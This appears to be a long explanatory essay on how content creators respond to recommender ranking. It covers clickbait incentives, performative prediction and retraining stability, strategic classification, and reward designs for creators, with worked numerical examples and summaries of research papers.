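*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), which news reports took as evidence that the ranking favours anger, also supports the distinction between what people value and what they engage with. The study compared the personal values of 715 X users, such as caring or tradition, with the values expressed in posts. Posts from accounts they followed matched their values fairly well (a correlation of 0.30), but the posts that the ranking promoted from those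 accounts did not (−0.15). The mismatch was much larger for Democrats than for Republicans, for whom it was close to zero, and a replication found a slight match for Republicans.

People's own likes and reposts matched their values, but their replies matched poorly or not at all. Epstein and colleagues suspect that X's heavy weight on replies causes the mismatch, but they haven't tested this. They also found that the total likes on a post reflected users' values less well than the users' own likes did. This is another reason to doubt the anger test, which used total likes.

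### Ranking by an imperfect measure of quality

No platform can observe q directly, and Immorlica and colleagues treat ranking by quality as an ideal. The claim that a platform could get more engagement by ranking for quality is therefore of little practical use unless the platform has a good enough substitute for q. The limitation doesn't affect their comparison of ranking by engagement with random recommendations, or their result about the cost of tricks.

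In the two-creator example, we can work out how accurate the platform's measure of quality must be. Suppose the measure is q + εb, where ε is the credit it mistakenly gives to tricks. If ε is larger than γ, tricks are still the easiest way to raise the score, so creators add them until users get nearly nothing, the same outcome as under engagement ranking. If ε is smaller than γ, creators use no tricks and the outcome matches a perfect quality ranking. With γ = 0.1, a measure that gives tricks a fifth of the credit it gives quality is no better than engagement, while one that gives them a twentieth works perfectly. The change would be less abrupt in practice because effort doesn't increase linearly, but a measure that is right most of the time can still fail if the tricks it rewards take little effort.

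The substitutes platforms actually use include ratings by paid staff and, as at YouTube, predicted survey answers. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its predictions typically correlated only about 0.2 with users' real answers. Random errors like these weaken the reward for quality even if creators can't exploit them. Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *Choosing the Right Weights*, therefore judge each signal by how well it reflects value, how hard it is to manipulate and how noisy it is.

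### Finding the bait after the click

Users in the model can see exactly how good a post is before they consume it. On a real platform, they see a headline or thumbnail that they may discover was misleading only after they click. *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (2024) argues that clicks often reflect doubt or even dissatisfaction rather than interest.

If users can't detect tricks at all before clicking, creators no longer need quality to keep them. In the two-creator example with γ = 0.1, creators would produce no quality and use up to 10 units of tricks. The average user would see 6.7 units of tricks and end up 6.2 worse off than if they had consumed nothing. Quality and tricks would no longer rise together, since quality would always be zero. Raising the cost of tricks would now clearly help, because doubling it would halve their number and there would be no quality to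 lose. Random recommendations would beat ranking by engagement by much more.

Real users are somewhere in between, because they can often guess. In *The Model of Clickbait* (Odora, 2025), a reader sees a headline but must click to see the evidence. Some outlets want to inform him, and others want only clicks. Those that want only clicks always choose a surprising headline and do no research in the last round of the game. He clicks anyway if he trusts the outlet enough, since the story might be true and useful. The honest outlets' work thus gives him a reason to click on clickbait, whereas in Immorlica and colleagues' model each creator must offset her own tricks with quality.

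Knowing the true value of every item doesn't solve the problem either. *Bandits Meet Mechanism Design to Combat Clickbait in Online Recommendation* (Kleine Buening, Saha and colleagues, 2023) considers a platform that always recommends the best item. The creator of that item can then exaggerate its description freely without losing the recommendation. In one example, the best item has a value of 0.8 and the platform would like 88% of users to click on it, but the creator chooses a description that gets everyone to click. This lowers the platform's payoff from 0.67 to 0.60.

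### Can loyal audiences stop it?

Users who feel cheated do sometimes stop coming back. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports that Facebook removed some quality controls, including its clickbait penalty, for a random group of users. After a month, those users were seeing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. YouTube's demotion of tabloid-style videos had lowered watch time by 0.5% after three weeks, but eventually raised it. According to the paper, such reversals are rare, but changes to content quality are one of the main exceptions.

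These losses give a platform a reason to discourage tricks, but they give an individual creator very little reason to avoid them. If one misleading video makes someone slightly less likely to open YouTube next year, nearly all of the loss falls on people other than the video's creator.

Suppose a creator has followers who see all her posts regardless of ranking, and each unit of tricks reduces her payoff by L because some of them leave. This has the same effect as raising γ by L. With γ = 0.1, a loss below 0.9 makes her use fewer tricks but also invest less in quality. Above 0.9, she uses no tricks and competes on quality alone.

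Followers also have to notice poor quality. In Odora's model, an outlet that seeks clicks won't do any research just to win future clicks, because a reader who opens the article can see that it matches the headline but not whether it is correct. Fact-checking can give readers that information and make research worthwhile for the outlet. Readers can also miss what a writer leaves out. When Serra-Garcia paid writers for attention, readers who didn't look further formed more biased beliefs.

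Punishment also deters creators less when it is delayed. *Incentivizing High-Quality Content in Online Recommender Systems* (2023) shows that creators who care mostly about the near future may put little effort into quality if the platform is slow to learn who deserves an audience. It proposes algorithms that punish low-quality content. A creator who needs advertising money this month may reasonably accept losing followers next year.

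## Does retraining on the changed content settle down, and on what?

When creators adapt to a ranking, the platform retrains its model on the changed content, and creators adapt again. The theory of *performative prediction* shows that this cycle settles down if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model. The final model fits the content creators make in response to it, but a different model might have made better predictions, and different content might have been better for users.

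### Models that change their own data

Most of machine learning assumes that a model's predictions don't change the data. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) drops this assumption. In the paper, θ stands for a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and D(θ) stands for the data that the world produces once someone deploys that model. The function D is called the *distribution map*. For a recommender, D(θ) would cover the posts that creators make under model θ and users' reactions to them.

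A loss function, ℓ, measures how wrong a prediction is, for instance by squaring the difference between the predicted and the actual result. A model's *performative risk* is its average loss on the data that it brings about:

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over data z from D(θ)

Changing θ changes both the predictions and the data that test them. *Repeated retraining* ignores the second effect. Each round takes the data produced under the current model as given and picks the parameters that fit them best:

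θ_(t+1) = the θ with the lowest average loss on D(θ_t)

A model is *performatively stable* if retraining on the data it produces returns the same model. It is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk, which is measured for each model on the data it would itself produce. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) points out that a platform can check stability using only the current model's data. To check optimality, it would have to know what creators and users would do under every other model.

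### A biased coin

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. The same mathematics can describe a platform with two kinds of video, cooking and travel. The model predicts that a cooking video will succeed with probability 0.5 + θ and a travel video with probability 0.5 − θ. The true probabilities are

- cooking: 0.5 + μ + εθ
- travel: 0.5 − μ − εθ

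Here μ is the advantage that cooking videos have regardless of the prediction, and ε is the strength of the response to the prediction. For example, cooking creators who get more exposure might put more work into their videos, while travel creators become discouraged. Let μ and ε both be 0.2.

Suppose the first model gives every video a 50% chance of success (θ = 0). Cooking videos succeed 70% of the time, so retraining sets θ to 0.2. The higher predictions encourage cooking creators, whose success rate rises to 74%, and the next retraining sets θ to 0.24. Each round replaces θ with 0.2 + 0.2θ. With squared loss, the performative risk is 0.25 − 0.4θ + 0.6θ².

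| Model | θ | Predicted success of cooking videos | Actual success | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 50% | 70% | 0.2500 |
| First retraining | 0.2 | 70% | 74% | 0.1940 |
| Second retraining | 0.24 | 74% | 74.8% | 0.1886 |
| Third retraining | 0.248 | 74.8% | 74.96% | 0.1877 |
| Stable | 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.1875 |
| Optimal | 0.333 | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.1833 |

The stable model's predictions are exactly right on average, while the optimal model overestimates the success rate of cooking videos by almost 7 percentage points. The optimal model still has the lower loss because its exaggerated predictions make cooking videos succeed more often and travel videos fail more often, and a video's outcome is easier to predict when its chance of success is further from 50%.

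Retraining would undo this advantage. If the platform retrained the optimal model on its own data, θ would drop to 0.267, and the engineers would expect the loss to fall from 0.1833 to 0.1789. But creators would respond to the new, less extreme predictions, and the loss would rise to 0.186.

### When retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if ε is below γ/β. ε measures how strongly the world responds to the model, and γ and β describe the shape of the loss function.

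The *sensitivity*, ε, limits how far the data can move when the parameters change by one unit. Perdomo and colleagues measure this movement with the "earth mover's distance", the smallest average shift in the data points that turns one dataset into the other.

Suppose a graph of the loss against a single parameter is shaped like a valley, and retraining finds its lowest point. *Strong convexity*, γ, is the least amount by which the valley curves upwards. The more sharply it curves, the less a given tilt moves the lowest point. *Smoothness*, β, limits how much the slope can change when the data or the parameters change by one unit, and therefore how far new data can tilt the valley.

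Changing the parameters by one unit moves the data by at most ε. This changes the slope by at most εβ, which moves the lowest point by at most εβ/γ. If εβ/γ is below one, each round of retraining shrinks the gap between any two models by at least a fixed proportion, so repeated retraining brings them all to the same place. In the coin example, the gap shrinks by 80% each round, from 0.05 after the first retraining to 0.01 and then 0.002.

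Engineers usually train large models by *gradient descent*, adjusting the parameters a little at a time rather than finding the best fit from scratch. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) proves that the same threshold applies to gradient descent.

The theorem can't be used to predict whether a particular platform will settle. The loss of a neural network, such as X's transformer, generally has many valleys and flat stretches, so the theorem doesn't cover it. The sensitivity is also unknown. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no study that has recorded a distribution map from real deployments. The theorem still shows what to worry about, since retraining can fail if any of its conditions is missing.

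### How retraining fails

If the data are too sensitive to the model, retraining may never settle. Suppose a model predicts a single number, θ, and the result is 1 + εθ, so a higher prediction leads to a higher result. With squared loss, β equals γ and the threshold for ε is 1.

| Sensitivity | Successive values of θ | Stable value |
|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.5 | 0, 1, 1.5, 1.75, … | 2 |
| ε = 1 | 0, 1, 2, 3, … | none |
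| ε = 2 | 0, 1, 3, 7, … | −1 |

In the last row a stable model exists, but retraining moves away from it unless it starts exactly there.

If the loss has no curvature, retraining can also fail even when the data respond very weakly. When the loss is a straight line in θ, the best value is always at one end of the permitted range, and the data determine only which end. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which retraining jumps between 1 and −1 forever, however small ε is. A loss with a sharp kink can also keep retraining from settling, because a small change in the data can change its slope abruptly. In their example with ε = 0.1, θ swings between 2 and −5.

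If the data jumps suddenly as the model's predictions change, there may be no stable model. Suppose the result is 1 whenever the model predicts less than a half, and 0 otherwise. A model that predicts 1 gets a result of 0, so retraining makes it predict 0. The result is then 1, and the cycle repeats. Each retrained model fits the previous data perfectly but is as wrong as it could be on the new data. Predicting exactly a half would cut the squared loss from 1 to 0.25, but retraining would then move the prediction to 0.

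Engineers can make convergence more likely by penalizing large parameters, which gives the loss more curvature, but the model then fits the data less closely.

### When the stable model is the worst one

Perdomo and colleagues prove that every stable model lies within 2Lε/γ of every optimal one, where L bounds how much the loss can change per unit of movement in the data. If the response is weak and L is modest, a platform that retrains until its model stops changing will end up close to the optimum.

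But Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, show that L can be so large that this guarantee is worthless. They construct a case in which the stable model has the highest performative risk of all. In a simple version, β and γ are both 1, the data take the value z = 0.75θ, and the loss is θ²/2 − θz. Retraining sets θ to z, so it multiplies θ by 0.75 each time. The performative risk is θ²/2 − 0.75θ² = −0.25θ². (Only differences in loss matter, so a negative value is fine.)

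| Retrainings | θ | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −0.250 |
| 1 | 0.75 | −0.141 |
| 2 | 0.563 | −0.079 |
| 3 | 0.422 | −0.044 |
| Limit | 0 | 0 |

Each retraining improves the fit to the latest data but produces a worse model once the data change in response. The process is heading for the worst available model, but the updates get smaller, which an engineer could easily take as a good sign. In this example, retraining behaves this way whenever ε is between γ/2β and γ/β.

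Miller and colleagues prove that every local minimum of the performative risk is a global minimum when the data's sensitivity to the model is below γ/2β and a further condition on how the data respond holds. A platform could then find the optimum by deploying slightly different models and moving towards the better ones. Miller and colleagues also propose a faster method, in which the platform estimates how the data respond to the model and then optimizes with that response included. Hron and colleagues' audit has a similar aim, but it starts from assumptions about what creators want rather than measurements of what they did.

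Economists debated a version of this problem long before machine learning. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts were generally impossible because the public would react to them. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Grunberg and Modigliani, proved that accurate forecasts can exist despite the reaction. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, shows that algorithms can find them efficiently, even when outcomes jump in response to a prediction.

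The solution can involve randomizing, so in the example where the result flips at a half, a model could predict 0.49 half the time and 0.51 the other half. Both the predictions and the results would then average 0.5. But these predictions are useless because they explain none of the variation in the results. Perdomo proves that a model can pass very demanding tests of this kind of accuracy and still have the highest performative risk of any model. His results cover predictions that change outcomes but not the features of each case, so they don't apply directly to creators, who change the content itself.

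### From loan applicants to creators

Strategic classification is a special case of performative prediction. In the standard version, a bank announces how it will score loan applications. Each applicant then chooses new features, x′, to maximize

benefit of x′ under the bank's rule − cost of changing from x to x′

The original applicants and their choices together determine the data the bank receives, so they define a distribution map. The performatively optimal rule is the one the bank would choose if it correctly anticipated how applicants would respond to it, which game theorists call a *Stackelberg equilibrium*.

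Perdomo and colleagues simulated this process with 18,357 records from a public credit-scoring dataset. They let applicants change three of ten features, such as the number of open credit lines. Retraining converged within a few rounds when applicants changed their features only a little, but did not converge when they changed them a lot.

The usual model assumes that loan applicants can change their features but not whether they will repay. Opening another credit card may raise someone's score without making them a safer borrower. Podimata's (2025) review of the field, *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality*, contrasts this with changes that improve the real outcome, such as studying harder to get into a university.

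Bait in a post doesn't fit neatly into either category. Unlike the extra credit card, it changes the outcome the model predicts, because people click. For a recommender that predicts engagement, bait would therefore count as a genuine improvement, even though it makes the post worse for the user.

Podimata also notes that most of this research assumes people know the rule that scores them, which is rarely true. A creator who guesses the rule from last month's hits may be responding to an older model than the one now in use. Creators also compete. In the standard model, whether one applicant gets a loan doesn't depend on anyone else's application, but a creator who copies a successful style reduces the exposure available to others who use it.

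### When many creators move at once

Suppose creators on a platform make either pranks or tutorials. Viewers get tired of what they see often, so each style's average engagement is 1 minus its share of all posts. The recommender retrains on the latest posts and scores each style by its engagement. Creators then split between the styles according to the exposure each one gets under the new ranking, which is given by the earlier formula with temperature τ.

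| Share of pranks after each retraining | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ = 1 | 60% | 45% | 52% | 49% | 51% |
| τ = 0.25 | 60% | 31% | 82% | 7% | 97% |
| Winner takes all | 60% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

An even split would be stable at both temperatures, but retraining reaches it only at the higher one. At the lower temperature, when one style has a small lead in predicted engagement, so many creators adopt it that it becomes overused, and they switch back after the next retraining. Users' tastes never change in this example.

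When the winner takes all, an arbitrarily small change in the model can make every creator switch content. Everyone switches to tutorials if pranks make up 51% of posts, and to pranks if they make up 49%. No finite ε bounds this response, so the convergence theorem doesn't apply. This cycle has a different cause from the missing equilibria in models of competition, where rivals can keep reacting to each other even if the ranking rule never changes.

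The swings also depend on how many creators react before the next retraining. If only half of them reconsider their style each time, the share of pranks at τ = 0.25 goes from 60% to 46%, 52% and 49%, and settles. Under winner-takes-all ranking, the share of pranks never settles, but it ends up swinging between a third and two thirds instead of between none and all. A platform can therefore be steadier when creators react slowly. Anything that makes them react together, such as a widely read post explaining the latest change to X's code, could make the swings larger.

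Delay can also make a platform look stable when it isn't. The basic theory assumes that the data have fully changed in response to one model before engineers train the next. If a platform retrains daily but creators need weeks to notice a change and make new videos, retraining may barely change the model for a while because creators haven't reacted yet.

Kehrenberg and colleagues describe an extension by Brown and colleagues that allows for gradual adaptation. In this version, the new data depend on both the current model and the previous data, and a model counts as stable only if people have also stopped adapting to it. This describes creators better, but Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no way to avoid impractically long waits when the platform has to learn from real responses that arrive slowly.

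Platforms also have to decide how often to deploy an updated model. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues compared deploying after every new observation with collecting more data first. In their simulations, frequent deployment generally worked better when the model had a weak effect on the data, and waiting worked better when the effect was strong. But the simulated data changed immediately after each deployment, so these results may not hold for creators who take weeks to change their work.

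### Predictable content is not always good content

A low performative risk means that a model accurately predicts the data its deployment produces, but it doesn't show that users benefit. In the earlier example with quality and bait, engagement was q + 2b and value to the user was q − b. Suppose, with the same costs, that the recommender scores each post on its quality and bait, and creators earn their post's score.

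| Weight on quality | Weight on bait | Creator's choice | Predicted engagement | Actual engagement | Value to user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | q = 1, b = 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | q = 1, b = 2 | 5 | 5 | −1 |

Both models predict engagement perfectly, so both have zero performative risk and are optimal. Both are also stable if retraining keeps the current weights when other weights would fit equally well. The platform can't use performative risk to determine which one is better for users.

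But the first model is fragile. Bait earns nothing, so creators don't use it, and the model gives bait no weight because the posts contain none. If a few creators try bait anyway, the next retraining will give it weight because it attracts engagement, and the platform will move to the second row.

A system can also lower its performative risk by *steering* people, which means changing their behaviour to make it easier to predict. The optimal model in the coin example does this by exaggerating. In a more extreme case, a recommender's predictions would always fulfil themselves, so that a post with a predicted 30% chance of going viral does so 30% of the time. A model that gives every post a 50% chance would then be perfectly calibrated but have a squared loss of 0.25. A model that picks hits and flops at random and gives them chances of 100% and 0% would have zero loss, but only because its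 predictions determine the results.

*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes a related concept, *performative power*, which measures how much a firm can change people's behaviour. A firm with high performative power can steer people towards outcomes that make it more money.

Ordinary retraining doesn't select models for their influence on people, which is why it stops at 0.25 in the coin example. But A/B tests could do so by accident. If a platform compared the stable and optimal models by their loss after deployment, it would choose the optimal one, whose loss is 0.1833 rather than 0.1875, even if nobody intended to influence people. This requires the response to happen separately within each test group. Users can respond separately, but creators mostly can't, because both groups see the same posts. Such tests would therefore be more likely to favour models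 that make users predictable than models that make creators predictable.

Worse predictions can even be a sign of success. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe American school districts that predict which students are unlikely to graduate and then offer them help. If the help works, the students graduate and the predictions turn out wrong. A district that chose its model purely for accuracy on the resulting data would have a reason to prefer one that led to less effective help. To avoid this, the district has to include the outcome it wants in the loss function, which Perdomo notes is possible in this framework.

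### A reminder to go to sleep

An experiment on a Chinese short-video platform with more than 400 million daily users suggests how a small change can push a recommender out of a settled state. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, analysed a spring 2022 campaign to reduce late-night use. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers it was late and time for bed. The platform raised the ranking scores of these videos between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random 10% of users. The boost ended for each user once one of the videos appeared in their feed.

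Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 users from the boosted group with 100,000 others. During the campaign week, late-night use was 14.75% higher in the boosted group, and total use was 2.18% higher. Late-night use stayed about 3.6% to 6.9% higher for eight weeks after the boost ended.

Their explanation is that the recommender had underestimated some users' interest in celebrity videos and related content. It rarely showed them such videos, so it collected little evidence that could correct the mistake. The campaign supplied that evidence, and the recommender learned from it. This resembles the model that gave bait no weight because its training data contained none. In both cases, the model's own choices had kept out the evidence that would have corrected it.

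The feeds changed in a way that fits this account. Over the following eight weeks, the share of games in the boosted group's recommendations was 3.9% higher than in the control group's, and the share of videos about books was 2.4% lower. The categories that gained most tended to be those that fans of celebrity videos had already been seeing before the experiment. Time spent on live streams, which the boost didn't affect, stayed the same, so it is less likely that the celebrities had simply made people like the platform more.

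The evidence that the recommender learned is still indirect, because Luo and colleagues didn't observe the updates to the model. Oddly, the share of celebrity videos themselves rose by only 0.6%, much less than the share of games. Only 18% of the boosted group saw a reminder, compared with 2% of the control group. If the reminders caused the whole difference in late-night use between the groups, they nearly doubled it among the people who saw one because of the boost. That is a surprisingly large effect for a video of less than 30 seconds, and it needs replication.

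Luo and colleagues studied users and didn't measure whether creators responded, for instance by making more gaming videos once the recommender began to favour them. Their comparison, like an ordinary A/B test on users, would probably have missed such a response. They also didn't measure users' sleep or well-being. The platform's engagement figures would make the campaign look like a success, although its stated purpose was to get people to put down their phones.

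## Which objectives hold up when creators optimize against them?

A recommender can settle down and predict engagement perfectly while users lose out, so stability and accuracy are not enough to justify an objective. An objective holds up if it passes three tests after creators have adapted to it:

- **Settling:** creators stop changing what they make.
- **Welfare:** users get a lot of value from the content they end up with.
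- **Tracking:** a higher score still means a better post.

Rewarding creators for engagement passed only the settling test in the first worked example. The creator settled on a post that left the user worse off, and adding more bait would have raised the engagement score while further lowering the post's value to the user. Tracking matters even while users are doing well, because a platform that uses the score to judge its next change needs the score to reflect value to users.

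### Paying for enjoyment instead of views

One option is to pay creators for how much users enjoy their work rather than for how many people see it. Suppose 90 users get 0.1 units of value from any general-interest video. Another 10 want a physics lecture, which is worth 1 unit to each of them and nothing to anyone else. One creator can make only general videos, while Priya can make either kind. The platform shows each user the best match, breaking ties at random.

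| Priya makes | Her views | Value to her viewers | Value to all users |
|---|---|---|---|
| A general video | 50 | 4.5 | 9 |
| A physics lecture | 10 | 10 | 19 |

She makes the general video if her pay depends on views and the lecture if it depends on value to users. Users are twice as well off with the lecture, and this ratio grows as the general videos get worse. If the general videos are worth only 0.01 to each viewer, the lecture raises the total value to users from 0.9 to 10.9.

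*How Bad is Top-K Recommendation under Competing Content Creators?* proves that the loss from paying creators for exposure has no upper limit when users always take the top item. When creators earn in proportion to users' enjoyment, the best possible total enjoyment is always less than twice what users actually get. This guarantee improves slowly as the platform offers each user more items. With the low level of randomness in users' choices that the paper simulates, going from one item to five lowers the limit from 2 times to 1.84 times.

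A similar guarantee holds on average over time even if creators never settle, as long as they learn by trial and error and eventually do about as well as they would have by always making their best single kind of content.

The paper calls this reward "engagement", but it defines engagement as the user's enjoyment and assumes the platform knows how well each item suits each user. The paper therefore doesn't support rewarding creators for clicks or replies.

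### When a better match should lower total pay

Even paying for enjoyment can leave too many creators making the same thing. Yao, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Incentives in Recommender Systems*, study rewards that meet two conditions that seem reasonable. The first, merit, requires that a better match never earns less than a worse one and that a rival's improvement never raises a creator's pay. The second requires that the total paid to all creators never falls when one of them improves. Paying for views and paying for enjoyment meet both conditions.

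Suppose there are ten creators and twenty users. Eleven users want football, and the other nine each want something different. Each creator can serve one interest, each user watches one video, and a creator who serves a user alone earns 1. If all ten creators make football videos, the total pay per football fan is at least 1, because it can't fall as more creators join. Each creator therefore gets at least a tenth of 11, or 1.1. Moving to a niche would pay only 1, so everyone keeps making football videos and nine users get nothing they want. The total value is 11 out of a possible 20.

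Yao and colleagues prove that, in large versions of this example, any reward meeting both conditions achieves at most K/(K+1) of the best possible welfare, where K is the number of items that get a user's attention. When K is 1, this limit is one half, so the earlier guarantee of "less than twice" can't be improved.

Their solution is to drop the second condition. Let σ_k be the k-th best match score for a user, with σ_(n+1) = 0 for n creators. In the simplest version, the creator ranked *i* earns

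reward = Σ f_k × (σ_k − σ_(k+1)), summed from k = i to n

where f_k is a pay rate that never rises with k. If each user watches one item, f_1 is 1 and the other rates are zero, so the top creator earns her lead over the runner-up. This is what the user would lose if she quit. Two equally good football videos now earn nothing, so one of their creators is better off moving to a niche. The ten creators end up serving ten different interests, and the total reaches 20.

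The same rule would stop Carla and Dan from endlessly chasing each other, and would lead them to the split of subjects that is best for users. When the pay rates match how users divide their attention between ranks, a creator's profit from any change she makes equals the change in total welfare, counting her costs. Every profitable move therefore increases welfare, so creators can't keep cycling through the same choices. They can still get stuck at an outcome that would improve only if several of them changed together.

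Creators might resist the rule because someone's income could collapse when a rival catches up, even if her own work is as good as ever. The rule also works best when the reward is money, because a platform that rewards creators with exposure has to give each view to somebody or show nothing.

### A feed that sometimes shows nothing

*A Game-Theoretic Approach to Recommendation Systems with Strategic Content Providers* (Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz, 2018) introduces a rule that sometimes shows nothing. For each user, the rule draws a random number between 0 and 1, then picks at random among the items whose value to that user is at least that number. If no item qualifies, it shows no recommendation. The rule is called the *Shapley mediator* because each creator's chance of being shown equals their *Shapley value*, the average amount they would add to the value of the user's best available item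 if creators joined one at a time in random order.

In their example, the first creator can make item A or item B, and the second can make only item C.

| Item | Value to user 1 | Value to user 2 | Value to user 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

If the platform always shows the best match, A is shown to two users and B to one. The first creator therefore makes A, and users get a total of 2, although B would have given them 2.6. Under the Shapley mediator, A gets 0.7 views on average and B gets 1.6, so she makes B, and users get 2.145. They don't get the full 2.6 because the mediator sometimes shows the weaker item or nothing at all.

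Under this rule, creators who keep making changes that benefit them always reach a stable outcome eventually. Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz also prove that a rule that always recommends something can't both guarantee a stable outcome and meet their fairness conditions, one of which is that the best match appears more often than the others.

But under the Shapley mediator, there is no limit to how far users' total value can fall below the best possible. In the football example, it gives each creator 1.1 views for joining the crowd and 1 for serving a niche, so creators end up neglecting nine users. The rule is safer for advertisements that interrupt something people already enjoy, because users are then best off seeing no advertisement. In that case, the best possible total is at most four times what users get.

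### Why effort can fade

A reward also has to arrive soon enough to matter. *Incentivizing High-Quality Content in Online Recommender Systems* studies platforms that learn which creators to recommend from their past work. Under LinHedge, one of the standard algorithms it analyses, a creator's chance of being recommended is roughly proportional to

exp(η × total value of their past content to this user)

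where η is the learning rate. Such algorithms usually lower η over time so that a few new results don't overturn what they have learned. But this also means that good work today has less and less effect on tomorrow's recommendations.

Suppose a creator values the next round's income at 90% of this round's, an effort of p costs p², and a recommendation is worth 1. The paper's limit on effort is then about 9η. If η is 1/√t in round t, effort can't exceed about 0.09 in round 10,000 or 0.009 in round one million. Such low effort is rational, because more effort would cost the creator more than the slightly better chance of being recommended is worth.

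The proposed remedy is to permanently stop recommending any creator whose quality falls below a threshold. Suppose there are P creators, who discount the future by a factor β and lose p^c in utility by exerting effort p. The threshold is set just under the break-even point, (β/P)^(1/c), where the utility lost by meeting it today equals the present value, β/P, of a 1/P chance at the next recommendation. With ten creators and the numbers above, each maintains an effort of almost 0.3 until the last round, when there are no future recommendations to lose.

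A more complex version sets a separate standard and audience for each creator. If all users want the same thing, giving one creator the entire audience supports an effort of almost 0.95, because she has much more to lose. If tastes differ, the platform can assign creators to different groups of users.

These guarantees require the platform to see the quality of every creator's content after each round, including content it didn't recommend. Even if each review wrongly failed only 1% of adequate creators, 63% of them would be gone after 100 reviews. Removing creators temporarily would be fairer but would deter them less.

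### Designing for the response

A platform can also train its ranking model to anticipate what creators will do. In *Performative Recommendation*, Eilat and Rosenfeld (2023) added a term to the usual training objective that rewards diversity in the content they expected creators to make after the model is deployed. They tested this on 1,520 restaurants from Yelp, with simulated owners who changed features such as the cuisine to suit their likely customers.

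Over ten rounds of retraining, a model trained only for accuracy reduced diversity by about 40%. Reordering its recommendations to make them look more varied barely helped, because the restaurants themselves were becoming more alike. The model that anticipated the restaurants' responses soon doubled the original diversity but lost about 13% of ranking accuracy. Diversity fell immediately when the researchers switched off the diversity reward after five rounds, so the platform has to keep rewarding diversity to maintain it.

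The method is limited because any model, however it is trained, pulls two creators with exactly the same potential audience in the same direction. The experiment also measures diversity rather than user welfare, so it can't show whether customers would have preferred the new restaurants.

A platform may also recommend content that a particular user doesn't want, to motivate the creator. Chen, Li and Preuss (2026), in *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms*, call this an attention subsidy. Suppose a creator puts in more effort for a larger audience, so that the quality of her videos equals a tenth of her audience size. With ten fans, quality is 1. Each fan gets value equal to the quality but spends time worth 0.5, so the total benefit is 10 × (1 − 0.5) = 5. If the platform adds a viewer with no interest in the subject, that viewer loses 0.5, but quality rises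 to 1.1 and the ten fans gain 0.1 each. The total benefit rises to 5.5.

In this model, creators below a certain ability get no audience, while those just above it get a substantial one. Chen and colleagues call this jump an "attention cliff". When the platform can also pay creators, it can motivate the most able ones without giving them ever more exposure. As advertising becomes more profitable, the platform relies more on payments and makes fewer unwanted recommendations.

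The subsidy doesn't necessarily benefit users overall, because the platform wants to maximize advertising revenue. If it knows exactly how much each viewer values good content, it chooses the content that creates the most value for viewers, then adds advertisements until they are no better off than if they had stayed away.

Platforms could instead change how they divide a fixed prize. In *Entry Barriers in Content Markets*, Zhu, Xie and Cheung (2025) show that the best division depends on whether the platform cares about average quality or the quality of the best post. Suppose three creators compete for a total prize of 1, and a post of quality q costs q² to make. If the best post wins the whole prize, average quality is 0.50 and the best post's quality averages 0.75. If the top two share the prize equally, average quality rises to 0.56, but the best post's average falls to 0.67.

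Zhu and colleagues also prove that charging an entry fee and adding it to the prize can raise quality. The result depends on the platform rewarding true quality. If it rewards engagement instead, a creator who is good at bait can afford the fee more easily than an honest creator whose posts get fewer clicks.

### What the proofs take for granted

| Design | Do creators settle? | How do users do? | What must the platform know? |
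|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for enjoyment (*How Bad is Top-K Recommendation*) | No guarantee | More than half of the best total | How well each item suits each user |
| Pay for leads (Yao and colleagues) | Yes | Best total possible, but not guaranteed | How well each item suits each user |
| Shapley mediator (Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz) | Yes | No general guarantee | How well each item suits each user |
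| Permanent removal (*Incentivizing High-Quality Content*) | An equilibrium exists, but creators may not reach it | Quality no longer fades | Quality of all content, shown or not |
| Anticipated responses (Eilat and Rosenfeld) | No guarantee | More variety, with unknown effects on welfare | Relevance ratings and how creators respond |
| Attention subsidies (Chen and colleagues) | The model assumes they follow the platform's plan | Advertising can absorb their gains | Quality of each item |

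Most of these designs pass the tracking test by assumption, because their score is the value to users. If the score were engagement instead, a better reward rule wouldn't help. For example, with only one creator, rewarding a creator's lead over the runner-up means rewarding the whole score, so the creator in the first worked example would still choose 2 units of bait. Yao and colleagues leave open what happens when the match scores are biased, and the paper on fading effort acknowledges that platforms may have to infer value from clicks, likes or comments.

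### Signals that are harder to fake

The choice of signal therefore matters at least as much as the reward rule. As in the earlier two-creator example, the outcome depends on whether it takes more effort to gain a point by faking than by making something better.

Fake approval is expensive to buy when a platform surveys viewers about individual posts, because the platform chooses whom to ask. Suppose a video has 100,000 real viewers, 2% of whom like it, and its creator buys 1,000 fake accounts. If all the fake accounts like the video, likes rise by 50%, from 2,000 to 3,000. In a random survey of viewers, only about 1% of those asked would be fake accounts, so even if they all gave five stars, they would raise an average of 3.5 to 3.51. The protection is weaker if real viewers rarely answer. If only 5% of them reply but every fake account does, the average rises to 3.75.

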